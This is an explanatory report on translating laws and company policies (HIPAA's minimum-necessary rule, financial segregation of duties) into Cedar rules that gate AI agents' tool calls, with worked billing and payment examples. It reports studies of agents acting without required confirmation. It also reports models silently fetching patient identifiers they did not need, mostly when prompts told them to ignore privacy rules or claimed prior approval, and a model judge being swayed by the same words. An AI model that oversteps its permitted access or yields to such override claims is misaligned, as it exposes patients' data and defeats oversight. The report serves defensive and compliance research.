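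Even a correctly captured condition can be lost before it is enforced. NIST's engine cannot test conditions, so the ordinary export grants conditional permissions unconditionally, which affected 98 of 715 permissions. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that omits those permissions, so that the engine denies the requests and another program has to check the condition. Whoever deploys the system has to know that they are choosing between false allows and false denies.

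### Fixing the meaning before writing the rule

The methods above check for mistakes after the model has written its rules. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) instead first builds a precise statement of what the policy should do, then has the model write Cedar rules to satisfy it.

The system breaks the requirements into small conditions and shows each one to a reviewer in plain English, next to the sentence it came from. Suppose a musician's requirements say that band members may download any track and that nobody may download a track under embargo. The reviewer approves "the user belongs to this album's band" and "the track is not under embargo" separately. The system then uses the approved conditions to calculate two sets of requests: a floor, which the final rules must allow, and a ceiling, outside which they must refuse every request. If the requirements list every way to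 get access, the two sets are the same.

The model then writes a candidate policy, and Cedar's analysis tool proves whether it lies between the two limits. If it doesn't, the tool finds a request that the candidate handles wrongly, such as a producer downloading an embargoed track. The system passes this example to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. On a set of 100 tasks with ready-made limits, a model solved 85 in one attempt. It solved 94 when it could retry with the tool's raw error messages, and all 100 when the system added the instructions.

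A policy can satisfy its limits and still be wrong if the limits are wrong. Vatsa and colleagues tested their system on 200 cases for which they had separately built reference policies. The system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies were proved to satisfy their approved limits, but those limits were wrong. Sixteen of these policies allowed requests that the reference denied, two denied requests that it allowed, and one did both.

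They also tried the method on requirements documents others had written for real or sample software. For each request derived from a document, they checked whether the generated vocabulary could express it and whether the policy then decided it correctly.

| Requirements | Requests | Reviewed limits: expressed | Reviewed limits: correct | Direct generation: expressed | Direct generation: correct |
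|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 208 | 181 | 179 | 189 | 51 |
| Course registration | 67 | 58 | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| Conference management | 41 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 16 |

In the healthcare documents, direct generation could express slightly more requests than the reviewed method but got most of them wrong. Its actions were so broad and its resources so generic that nearly any request fit, but they omitted the distinctions that mattered. The reviewed method's weakness was its limited vocabulary. It could not express 46 of the 316 requests, so a gate could not make sound decisions about them.

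These results probably overstate how well the method works a little. A language model wrote the requirements for the 200 reference cases from structured specifications, so they are more explicit than an ordinary policy manual. The reviewer can also be a language model, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. A compliance officer might catch wrong limits that a model approves, but might also start approving small conditions without reading them after reviewing many.

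### What happens when agents meet the rules

Comparing rules with a reference does not show how they affect an agent's work. Mondl and colleagues came closer to practice with an 88-rule medical policy. The researchers who drafted the policy had hand-coded 23 of its rules, but Mondl and colleagues gave the whole policy to a model, which wrote Cedar rules. Cedar's tools checked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never have an effect, and a second model judged whether the rules reflected the policy's text.

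They then replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks in an electronic medical record system. In one set of 300 runs, the 23 hand-coded rules had already reduced violations of those rules to zero. The new Cedar rules would have stopped 167 of these runs (55.7%). On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules would have stopped 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the agent's tools.

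The automatic translation covers more of the policy than the hand-coded rules did, but the figures do not show that the refusals were correct, since a gate that refused every change to a record would score 100%. The two policy rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate which patient it is working on and to get confirmation before it writes anything. Both rules make sense in a clinic. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again, but a replay of old runs cannot show whether it would then have finished the job. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage and did not measure task success.

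The figures also include rules that would not have come from the policy text alone. Of the 29 rules that blocked at least one call, 14 came from the earlier researchers' server code, which another model had transcribed into Cedar.

Yu and colleagues tested live agents, which is more informative. Without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls in the airline tests broke a rule, usually because the agent acted without the customer's confirmation. With the gate, 2.6% of the calls that went through broke a rule. In the retail tests, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

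With the gate, the share of airline tasks that the agent completed without any violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, and the share of retail tasks rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. The gate therefore did more than reduce violations by preventing the agent from acting, though the airline agent did make fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. The number of changes in retail barely fell. After a refusal, the agent could often ask for the missing confirmation and carry on.

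The violation rates depend on the rules used to count violations. Yu and colleagues used hand-written reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, which do not cover every sentence of either policy. Two of the retail rules were added only after an audit found that the reference had missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. Adding them raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The compiler had missed the same two clauses, which account for 21 of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate. When a compiler misses a clause, the gate refuses nothing under it, and the log of refusals gives no sign that the clause is missing.

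The results also depend on how the rules are interpreted. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before an update. The reference rules require a new "yes" for every change, while a more relaxed reading accepts one "yes" for a group of announced changes. Under the relaxed reading, the rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% for airline and from 30.8% to 13.6% for retail. The gate still reduces these rates to 2.6% and 5.3%, but the retail gain in violation-free tasks almost disappears.

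Using another model as a referee did not settle such questions. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls against the relevant policy clauses, and its verdicts matched the reference rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 came from different readings of the policy. In another 30, the model made a factual error, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Three came from errors in the reference rules, and one remained unresolved.

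### Starting from the law

All of these experiments begin with a company policy, a synthetic policy or a list of software requirements. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) starts from the law itself. Its pipeline, Policy-to-Tests (P2T), extracts rules from the HIPAA Privacy Rule and Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, and also from two voluntary standards. A model turns each passage into records with fields for the actor, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would show compliance. A second model call checks the records for faults, and a third repairs them.

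P2T produced 77 distinct rules from the Privacy Rule in an hour or less, for about $4. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator would need 6 to 10 hours. It is less clear whether the rules are good enough to use. P2T found rules in 76% of the HIPAA passages where human annotators did, and in 55% of the AI Act passages. The contents of its rules matched the annotators' much less closely, with an average similarity of 0.26 for HIPAA and 0.24 for the AI Act on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but Datla and colleagues also list recurring substantive errors. The model drops qualifiers, mishandles exceptions within exceptions, misses conditions stated in cross-referenced text, and confuses "may", "should" and "shall". These mistakes are damaging in a regulation with hundreds of cross-references, where an exception can decide whether a disclosure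 is lawful.

P2T labels 85.7% of its HIPAA rules as testable, while Garg and colleagues thought a program could completely check 17 of 84 HIPAA clauses. The two figures measure different things, because P2T calls a rule testable if some kind of evidence could settle whether an organisation complied, and that evidence can include logs, configuration files or a signed statement. P2T's records also state their conditions in English, so someone would have to translate them again before a gate could evaluate them.

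Datla and colleagues tried three of the HIPAA rules as filters on a chat assistant's answers. On 60 prompts, the share of answers that violated a rule fell from 34% to 5%, according to a model that checked each answer against the extracted rules. This check could not detect a rule that misstated HIPAA, and the trial did not include tool calls.

*Constitutional AI Protocol* (Sato, 2026) proposes an institutional way to check whether the translated rules match the law. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The draft has no official standing and expires on 10 December 2026 unless Sato renews it.

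Under the proposal, compliance specialists write a "Regulation Record" for each legal rule. The record cites the law, states the rule in plain language, lists the facts a gate needs, gives the condition for refusing a call, and names the events that should prompt a review, such as a court ruling. A regulator, or a provider it has licensed, signs the record. Software then compiles the record into Cedar, and developers import packages of signed records much as they would other software libraries. This would make someone with legal authority responsible for the step that the experiments leave out, and it would provide a regular process for updating the gate when the law is amended.

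The draft's examples show how much the record can leave unsettled. One covers Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which requires a lawful basis for processing personal data. The compiled rule would refuse a call that gives no basis, or one that gives consent as the basis when the person has not consented. But a caller can satisfy the rule by entering "legitimate interests", whether or not those interests justify the processing. The example names the European Data Protection Board as certifier but has a placeholder for the signature, so it is only an illustration.

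The draft also relies on a Cedar "priority mechanism" to resolve conflicts between laws. Cedar has no such mechanism. A matching "forbid" rule always wins, so the compiler would have to write the priorities into the conditions. That technical problem is fixable, but it is harder to fix the problem that specialists may translate the same law differently. Sato requires any two compilers to produce equivalent Cedar from the same record, but nothing comparable ensures that two specialists would write the same record from the same law.

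## Can the healthcare minimum-necessary rule be encoded?

The minimum-necessary rule can be encoded only in part. It requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what a purpose needs, and no program can derive that amount from the text of the regulation. But the regulation also requires each organisation to write down who may see what. A gate can enforce much of that written policy, although people still have to judge whether the policy sets the right limits.

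### What the regulation requires

Under 45 CFR 164.502(b), the minimum-necessary standard applies when a covered entity uses protected health information (PHI) internally, discloses it, or requests it from another organisation bound by HIPAA. It also applies to business associates, the contractors that handle PHI for covered entities.

Section 164.514(d), part of the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, sets out the detailed requirements. For internal uses, a hospital must identify which people or classes of people in its workforce need protected health information (PHI) for their jobs, which categories of PHI they need, and any conditions on access. It must then make reasonable efforts to hold staff to those limits. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, the hospital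 does not have to review each use individually.

For recurring disclosures, the hospital may adopt a standard protocol that limits what it sends. For any other disclosure, it must develop criteria and review each request individually. The same rules apply when the hospital requests PHI from other covered entities.

A hospital may accept certain requesters' judgment of how much information is necessary, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. These requesters are public officials, other covered entities, researchers with the right documentation, and professionals who work for the hospital as staff or business associates. The officials and professionals must state that they are asking for the minimum necessary. HHS adds that the hospital may always make its own determination instead.

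Finally, nobody may use, disclose or request an entire medical record without a specific justification. HHS's Q&A page *Minimum Necessary* explains that a hospital can provide this justification in its policies, by stating which purposes need the whole record, instead of justifying each case.

A gate can enforce much of this rule. The list of roles and categories can become "permit" rules, and so can a standard protocol with fixed fields. The gate should defer non-routine disclosures, because the regulation requires individual review. The text doesn't specify who must do the review, so a hospital could argue that a program may apply the criteria, but it is safer to send the request to a person. A person also has to decide whether it is reasonable to rely on a requester, because that is a subjective predicate.

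### The exceptions

The standard does not apply to:

1. disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment;
2. uses or disclosures made to the patient;
3. uses or disclosures under the patient's authorization;
4. disclosures to HHS when it investigates or checks compliance;
5. uses or disclosures that other law requires;
6. uses or disclosures that HIPAA's own administrative regulations require.

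The treatment exception is narrower than its usual summary, "treatment is exempt". It covers disclosures and requests but not uses, which four of the other five exceptions do cover. The standard therefore does not apply when a hospital's agent sends a record to an outside cardiologist who will treat the patient, but it does apply when the same agent reads the chart to brief the hospital's own doctor, because that is an internal use.

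The difference may matter little for doctors and nurses, since HHS lets a hospital's policy give everyone involved in treatment access to the whole record, as needed. But the hospital has to adopt that policy, and it could adopt a stricter one for agents. Encoding the rule as "if the purpose is treatment, skip the check" would remove a limit that the regulation keeps.

An exception also lifts only the minimum-necessary limit. For example, a disclosure under a patient's authorization must still match what the patient authorized. In Cedar, the exceptions therefore belong in the "unless" clause of a rule that forbids excessive access. Writing them as separate "permit" rules would grant access that other parts of the regulation may prohibit.

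### The rule change of November 2026

HHS published a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists the main changes, including a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to personal health apps, and provisions on sharing information with social services.

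Some of these changes are simple to encode. For example, a monitor that gives a records department 30 days to answer a patient only needs a new deadline. A change to the exceptions would matter more. In 2021, HHS proposed a new exception to the minimum-necessary standard for coordinating an individual patient's care. Anyone who maintains an encoding of the older text should check whether the final rule contains that exception, because if it does, the encoding will wrongly deny some requests that it used to refuse correctly.

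When patients fetch their own records through personal apps, the minimum-necessary standard doesn't limit what they receive, so the gate mainly has to check who is asking. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports calls for simpler identity verification and for records that AI can use.

In March, Maiti (2026) wrote in *Caging the Agents* that no published regulatory guidance addressed the security requirements of autonomous agents in healthcare. Maiti is an executive at a company that sells healthcare software. HHS's page on the minimum-necessary standard dates from 2002 and was revised in 2003, so hospitals have to decide for themselves how agents fit into a scheme built around staff roles.

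### Purpose, and why a role is a poor substitute

Whether data is necessary depends on the purpose it is used for. Suppose an agent calls a tool that returns a patient's HIV test result. The agent probably needs the result to check a new prescription for drug interactions, but does not need it to bill for a broken wrist. The tool, the patient number and the data are identical in both cases, so a gate that checks only the call can't allow one and block the other.

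According to *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a commentary by the law firm Bricker Graydon, the original proposal listed factors for judging whether a limit was reasonable, such as how much a disclosure would increase the number of people with access. HHS left these factors out of the regulation. They would have helped a privacy officer more than a programmer, because they set no threshold that a program could test.

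Hospitals use roles instead, because a sign-in token can carry a role and nobody has to ask why the person wants the record. But role-based rules can be both too loose and too strict. A policy that lets nurses open whole records also lets a nurse look up a neighbour out of curiosity. One that limits billing clerks to codes and dates blocks a clerk who has to explain to an insurer why a scan was necessary. Checking appointments and care-team lists reduces these errors, but a nurse covering a shift at short notice may not appear on either.

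Choosing a role is harder for an agent because the regulation refers to persons in the workforce, and an agent is not a person. A hospital could let an agent inherit its user's role. An agent working for a nurse could then read every chart the nurse may open, in full and within seconds, even if the nurse would have looked at only two pages. Alternatively, the hospital could give each agent its own entry in the policy, with only the access its task requires.

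The second option suits agents better than human staff. A person's reason for opening a chart is usually unrecorded, but an agent often starts from a work item that another system created, such as a claim number in a queue. The gate can treat that work item as evidence of purpose, provided the model cannot create or alter it.

### A billing agent and one claim

Take an illustrative hospital agent that handles a claim for an MRI scan of a patient's knee on 3 March. HIPAA classes billing as payment, so the treatment exception is no help. The hospital may use PHI for its own payment activities, and the minimum-necessary standard limits how much. A compliance officer might write this policy:

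| Task type | Permitted fields | Patient scope | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the claim | Name, birth date, insurance number, diagnosis and procedure codes, treating provider | Patient on the claim | 3 March |
| Send the insurer supporting evidence | Visit notes, test results, scan report | Patient on the claim | 3 March |
| Collect an unpaid balance | Name, address, amount owed, date of service | Patient on the claim | 3 March until the patient pays |

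The minimum-necessary standard largely does not apply to the first task. HIPAA prescribes electronic formats for claims, and HHS confirms that the sixth exception covers every data element these formats require, whether always or only in certain situations. For those elements, the gate can check the format without assessing whether the data is necessary. The exception does not cover the rest of the chart.

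The second task needs a rule. With simplified names, and with dates written as whole numbers such as 20260303, it could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (
  principal is BillingAgent,
  action == Action::"readRecord",
  resource
)
when {
  context.claim.task == "send_evidence" &&
  context.input.patient_id == context.claim.patient_id &&
  ["visit_note", "test_result", "scan_report"]
    .containsAll(context.input.categories) &&
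  context.input.from_date >= context.claim.service_start &&
  context.input.to_date <= context.claim.service_end
};
```

The model supplies everything under "input" and the billing system supplies everything under "claim", so the agent can't widen its own access by describing the task differently. The gate rejects any call with a missing field.

If the agent sends an empty list of categories, the "containsAll" test passes because the list contains nothing outside the permitted three. If the tool then treats an empty list as a request for every category, the agent will receive the whole record for that day. To prevent this, either the rule has to reject empty lists or the tool has to return nothing for them.

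**The rule can block a lawful request.** The insurer asks for proof that the patient tried six weeks of physiotherapy before the scan. HIPAA's definition of payment includes reviews of medical necessity, so the hospital may send the physiotherapy notes. Because the insurer is another covered entity, the hospital may also rely on the insurer's view of what is necessary, if that is reasonable. But the notes date from January and February, outside the time window, so the gate blocks the agent from reading them.

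**The rule can allow an excessive request.** On 3 March the patient also had an HIV test at the same hospital, unrelated to the knee. The agent asks for all test results from that day. The patient, category and dates all match, so the gate lets the agent read the HIV result, even though the claim does not need it and the hospital could easily have kept it separate.

Each error has an imperfect remedy. Opening the window three months earlier would admit the physiotherapy notes, but also everything else from those months, so it seems better to keep the narrow window and refer unusual requests to a billing supervisor. To exclude the HIV test, the rule could require every result to belong to the same order as the scan, which works if the hospital's systems record that link. Neither remedy helps when a doctor has typed the knee findings and an unrelated diagnosis into the same note, because the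 gate can only release or withhold the whole note.

A hospital can also build the limits into the tools that an agent uses. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that study why insurers refuse claims. The agents' four analytical tools accept only a claim number, so the model never chooses the fields or dates. The limits are then in the tools' code, which a compliance officer may find harder to read than a Cedar rule. The system also removes identifiers from the finished report, and in tests on synthetic claims it removed all 280 that it identified. This step doesn't limit what the agents read while preparing the report.

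### How often agents fetch identifiers they don't need

In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured this gap between what an agent reads and what it reveals. They gave five models three tools for reading the records of 100 synthetic patients. Two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third returned ten identifying fields, including the patient's name, address and Social Security number. Its description included an instruction to use it only when a task explicitly required such details.

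Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, did not require identifiers. The other four, such as confirming a patient's date of birth, did. Lee and colleagues replaced the identifiers in every record with invented values, called canaries, that a program could search for later. In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote its answer from what the tools returned. If it called the identifier tool but no canary appeared in the answer, Lee and colleagues counted the trial as silent access.

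They also varied the system prompt and the user's request. The system prompt set one of four levels of restriction: an order to gather everything with every tool, no instruction about privacy, a plain instruction to access PHI only when strictly necessary, or a formal policy modelled on the minimum-necessary standard. The request came in seven styles, one plain and six that applied pressure, for instance by citing an emergency, telling the model to ignore privacy rules, or claiming that someone had already approved every tool call. They tested three models on five wordings of the requests and two models on one, for 374,000 trials in all.

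The table gives the results for the tasks that needed no identifiers, averaged over the three levels without the order to gather everything.

| Model | Fetched identifiers | Fetched them silently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

These averages give a lot of weight to pressure, since six of the seven request styles applied it. When the user simply asked for the task, the first three models fetched identifiers in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. When the user claimed that the calls already had approval, they fetched them in 43% to 76%. In routine use, an agent would probably behave more as it did with the simple request, unless someone pasted in a message claiming authority. The comparison between models is also imprecise, because Lee and colleagues ran Claude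 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only once each and the models' reasoning settings differed.

Stricter written limits reduced unneeded calls but did not eliminate them. For the first three models, the rate of unneeded calls fell from 13.8–96.9% under the instruction to gather everything to 1.3–6.7% under the formal policy. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because few hospitals would tell an agent to use every tool. Of the unneeded calls that remained under the formal policy, 48% to 93% left no trace in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed about half or more of them. All of this silent access came from requests that told the model to override the rules, told it to pull the full record first, or claimed approval.

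Reading more did not clearly help the agents either. Answers written after an unneeded call scored about the same for completeness as answers written without one, although agreement between the two scoring models was only moderate.

Restriction also led to missed lookups. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers without need, but under the plain instruction it skipped 15.4% of the calls that the identifier tasks required. No gate can catch an agent that should confirm a patient's phone number but never looks it up.

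#### Adding a gate

Lee and colleagues then tested three gates on calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the formal policy. Of these calls, 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were necessary. None of the gates received the patient's data.

| Gate | False allows | False denies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro judging its own calls | 12 (0.9%) | 48 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judging them | 0 | 22 (0.6%) |
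| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.7% of the trials that needed no identifiers. Each gate reduced it to nearly zero. All 12 false allows came from requests that told the model to ignore privacy constraints, which suggests that the same words can sway a model both when it does the task and when it acts as the judge.

The fixed rule was guaranteed a perfect score because it used the same labels that Lee and colleagues used to mark calls as necessary or unnecessary. The two model gates received the same criterion in their instructions. Lee and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound. The test shows that once someone has decided which tasks need identifiers, enforcing the decision is easy, and a plain rule does it at least as well as a model. Lee and colleagues made that decision themselves from clinical guidelines, and no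 clinicians checked it. They measured false denies only for plain requests and claimed emergencies, and did not test instructions hidden in documents.

The rates also do not measure HIPAA violations. Lee and colleagues write that the standard exempts treatment, which states the exemption more broadly than the regulation does, but they are right that the law limits access by role and does not require a review of every internal use. They present a requirement that each call be necessary as a stricter rule that a hospital may choose to impose on agents. If a hospital's policy validly gave its clinical agents access to the whole record, many of the calls that Lee and colleagues counted as unnecessary would be lawful.

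In another respect, their test is too lenient. The identifier tool always returned all ten fields, so an agent with a good reason to look up a phone number also received the Social Security number, and the trial counted as correct. To meet the standard more closely, a hospital would split the tool or add a list of fields to the tool's arguments, as in the billing example.

### Emergency override

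Strict limits can harm patients if a clinician urgently needs a record that the rules withhold. HIPAA's Security Rule, the companion regulation on electronic records, requires covered entities to have a procedure for obtaining necessary PHI in an emergency. Many hospitals meet this requirement with an override called "break the glass". The system warns the clinician that the record is restricted, asks for a reason, opens the record, and logs the event for the privacy office to review.

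The break-the-glass override restrains people because they must sign their name to a reason and may have to defend it. A model can produce a plausible reason every time and faces no consequences for doing so. In the trials by Lee and colleagues, a false claim of an emergency led to no silent access under the formal policy, but a false claim of approval led to silent access by Qwen3.6-Plus in 38.2% of cases. An agent should therefore not be able to trigger the override by claiming a reason. A signed-in clinician should trigger it through a channel that the agent cannot write to, for one named patient and a short time. A billing agent does not handle emergencies, so it needs no override.

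Lee and colleagues also want every refusal to come with an override that a person attests to and the system logs, because staff may look for ways around hard blocks. In Cedar, whoever encodes the rule has to decide which limits the override lifts and write it as an exception into each of those "forbid" rules. Some limits should stay in place. For example, psychotherapy notes have their own short list of exceptions, which does not include another clinician urgently wanting to read them for treatment.

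The override log helps hospitals maintain the policy as well as catch abuse. If emergency nurses break the glass on every shift to see the same category of data, the hospital has probably set their role too narrowly, and changing the role list could prevent the gate's false denials.

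## Can segregation of duties in finance be encoded?

Most of segregation of duties can be encoded. Its core is a comparison of names, such as whether the person approving a payment also entered the invoice, and a program can check this if it has a reliable record of who did what. However, it cannot establish that two approvals came from independent judgments, which becomes a serious gap when agents do the work.

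### Where the duty comes from

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*15 USC 7262*), the main American statute on the subject, requires a public company's annual report to state that management is responsible for "an adequate internal control structure" and to assess whether that structure works. It does not name segregation of duties or list the controls that would make a structure adequate.

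Companies fill this gap with a control framework. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies, and its *AS 2201* requires the auditor to use the same framework as management. Most American companies use the one from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's framework does name the duty, and expects management to divide incompatible work, generally by having different people record transactions, authorize them, approve them and handle the related asset. For example, a manager who authorizes credit sales should not also keep the records of what customers owe or handle their cash.

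COSO accepts alternative controls where segregation of duties is impractical, for instance because a small company cannot afford more staff, and the PCAOB has auditors evaluate whether those alternatives work. A gate that refused every payment from a one-person accounts office would therefore be stricter than the framework. The encoder could let such payments through and list them for the owner to review each month, but the control would then depend on the owner reading the list, which the gate can't enforce.

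Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* leaves even more to the organisation. It has a blank where the organisation lists the duties that need separating, and it requires access permissions to match. NIST's explanation mentions dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". An agent can hold a role, but the control concerns the duties of individuals, so the wording does not settle whether an agent can be one of the separated parties.

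Someone encoding segregation of duties starts from the company's own list of conflicting duties, much as someone encoding a hospital's access rules starts from its list of who may see which information.

### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Clark and Wilson (1987) made separation of duty a central idea in computer security with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about keeping secrets. In their purchasing example, different people authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment, so a false payment requires a conspiracy. They also held that whoever certifies a program should not be able to run it. For a gate, this means the engineer who edits the payment rules should not be able to approve payments.

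Computer scientists have since defined several versions of the rule:

- Static separation limits the roles a person may hold. Given a set of conflicting roles, no user may hold *n* or more of them.
- Dynamic separation limits the roles a person may use at once. A user may hold conflicting roles, but no session may have *n* or more of them active.
- History-based separation limits what a person may do to a particular item. Whoever created a payment may not approve that payment, but may approve others.

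With C for the set of conflicting roles, the conditions are:

```
static:   for every user u,      |roles(u) ∩ C|  < n
dynamic:  for every session s,   |active(s) ∩ C| < n
history:  for every payment p,   approver(p) ≠ creator(p)
```

The American standard for role-based access control (RBAC), published in 2004, defines the static and dynamic versions. Suppose an office has two clerks, Ana and Ben, and the conflicting roles are entering and approving payments, with *n* set to 2. Under static separation each clerk gets one role, so payments stop when either is ill. Under dynamic separation both clerks can hold both roles, but Ana can enter a payment, sign out, sign in again as an approver and approve it. History-based separation stops this but still lets her approve Ben's payments. It most closely addresses the fraud that COSO describes, but the gate needs a record of every payment. Static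 separation needs only the role list, which an administrator can check when assigning roles.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty*, distinguish constraints on mutually exclusive roles from the goal they serve, which is that it takes at least *k* people to hold all the permissions for a sensitive task. A program can quickly check whether a company's roles satisfy a constraint. Checking the goal directly and checking whether a set of constraints guarantees it are both coNP-complete, which means that no known method for either is fast in every case.

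Despite this result, checking is usually practical because *k* is usually small. For a two-person rule, a program only has to confirm that no single user holds every permission. For a three-person rule in a company with 1,000 users, it has to check 499,500 pairs, which takes a computer very little time. A more practical danger is that the constraint doesn't achieve its goal. For example, a company may forbid anyone to be both clerk and approver, yet have a "month-end support" role that includes the permissions of both. Someone with that role could pay a fictitious supplier alone without violating the constraint. Commercial conflict-checking software looks for such combinations of permissions.

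### Paying one supplier

In an illustrative accounts department, people and agents use four tools: createVendor, enterInvoice, approvePayment and releasePayment. Company policy requires that the approver did not create the vendor or enter the invoice, and that whoever releases the payment did not approve it. Without these limits, one party could invent a vendor, bill the company and send the money.

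| Date | Call | Caller | Where the record is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | createVendor: Northway Supplies | Ana | Supplier register |
| 3 March | enterInvoice: number 4417, $8,400 | Ben | Accounts ledger |
| 10 March | approvePayment: number 4417 | To be decided | Accounts ledger |
| 12 March | releasePayment: number 4417 | To be decided | Bank portal |

In Cedar, the approval rule could look like this:

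```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"approvePayment",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has person_id &&
  context has vendor_created_by &&
  context has invoice_entered_by &&
  context.person_id != context.vendor_created_by &&
  context.person_id != context.invoice_entered_by
};
```

Suppose Ana tries to approve the invoice on 10 March. Her call contains an invoice number and her identity, but the gateway can't tell from these that she created the vendor five weeks earlier. It can't tell from her role, because she is a legitimate approver of other invoices, or from the agent's recent history, because AWS's hosted service looks back at most 24 hours within one session. The gateway has to find the invoice's vendor, look up who created that vendor, and pass the answer to Cedar. The rule then blocks Ana and Ben. Their colleague Carla can approve the payment if a separate "permit" rule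 allows her to.

The rule blocks a call if a fact is missing, but it doesn't protect against a fact in the wrong format. It allows a call when two identifiers differ, so a garbled identifier can get a call approved, whereas the rule for patient records required a match and would have refused it. If the supplier register lists Ana as "amoreno" and the sign-in system lists her as "E10442", the gate lets her approve her own vendor. NIST warns that violations of this control can span several systems, and a company needs one personnel number across all of them for the comparison to be valid.

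The rule also doesn't cover changes to a vendor's payment details. Suppose Carla changed Northway's bank account number on 5 March. She neither created the vendor nor entered the invoice, so the gate lets her approve a payment that may go to an account she controls. The rule has to check the approver against everyone who has edited the vendor's payment details, as well as the vendor's creator.

### Splitting a payment

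Many companies require a second person's approval only above a certain amount. With a threshold of $10,000, someone can split a $24,000 bill into three invoices of $8,000, and none of them needs approval. COSO notes that a manager's review of every purchase over $1 million caps the company's exposure but "does not cover all transactions".

An agent could split a payment without intending to deceive anyone. If the gate refuses a $24,000 payment and the error message gives the limit, making smaller payments is an obvious way to finish the task.

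The usual remedy is to add up payments, for example by requiring approval whenever the payments requested for one supplier in the past 30 days, including the new one, exceed $10,000. Like the corrected transfer cap in Dogwood, the rule should count requested payments instead of completed ones. It should also group payments by bank account, because someone may have registered the same supplier twice.

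A cumulative rule creates extra work for honest staff. A supplier that delivers $4,000 of paper every week crosses the limit in the third week, and from then on every delivery needs approval. The company could exempt invoices that match a purchase order whose full value someone has already approved. A patient fraudster can still evade the rule by spreading payments over more than 30 days. Whether someone split a bill to avoid approval is a subjective predicate because it depends on intent, and the total is only a substitute for it.

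### Tying the approval to the payment

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) point out in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that dividing roles does not bind an approval to the exact transaction the system later carries out. In their design, the agent can only submit a structured proposal. An independent program checks the proposal against the company's rules and any required human approval, and issues a token that permits one execution.

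The token contains a hash, a short code computed from the proposal's fields, including the recipient, amount, asset and payment method. If any field changes, the hash changes too. The component that sends the money applies this test to proposal I at time t:

```
execute(I, t) only if
    the token is authentic
    and the token matches hash(I)
    and t < the token's expiry time
    and nobody has used the token before
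```

Suppose Carla approves a bank transfer of $8,400 to Northway's account, and her approval is valid until 5 pm on 12 March. If the agent tries to release the money to a different account, the hash no longer matches and the transfer fails. A second attempt to pay the same invoice with the same token also fails. The expiry time only sets a deadline, so to prevent the money from leaving before 12 March, a company has to add the payment date to the proposal's fields and check it at release.

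Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 scripted cases drawn from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Of these, 36 involved an attempted unauthorized action. An agent with direct access got all 36 through. A version that checked the rules in the agent's own orchestration software let 20 through, and the token design let none through. All three setups accepted the eight legitimate cases.

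No language model took part and the design blocks these attacks by construction, so the zero does not estimate real-world security. The 20 failures are more informative. The ordinary checks caught excessive amounts and missing approvals, but they missed reused approvals, outdated policies, injected instructions, and changes to the recipient or payment method after the check. A company whose encoded rule only compares names could have the same weaknesses.

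A token also cannot improve the decision behind it. As Gong and colleagues explain, a program can require two approvers to use different keys and record a signed statement that goods arrived, but it cannot verify that the statement is true or that the approver understood the payment.

### Measuring separated roles

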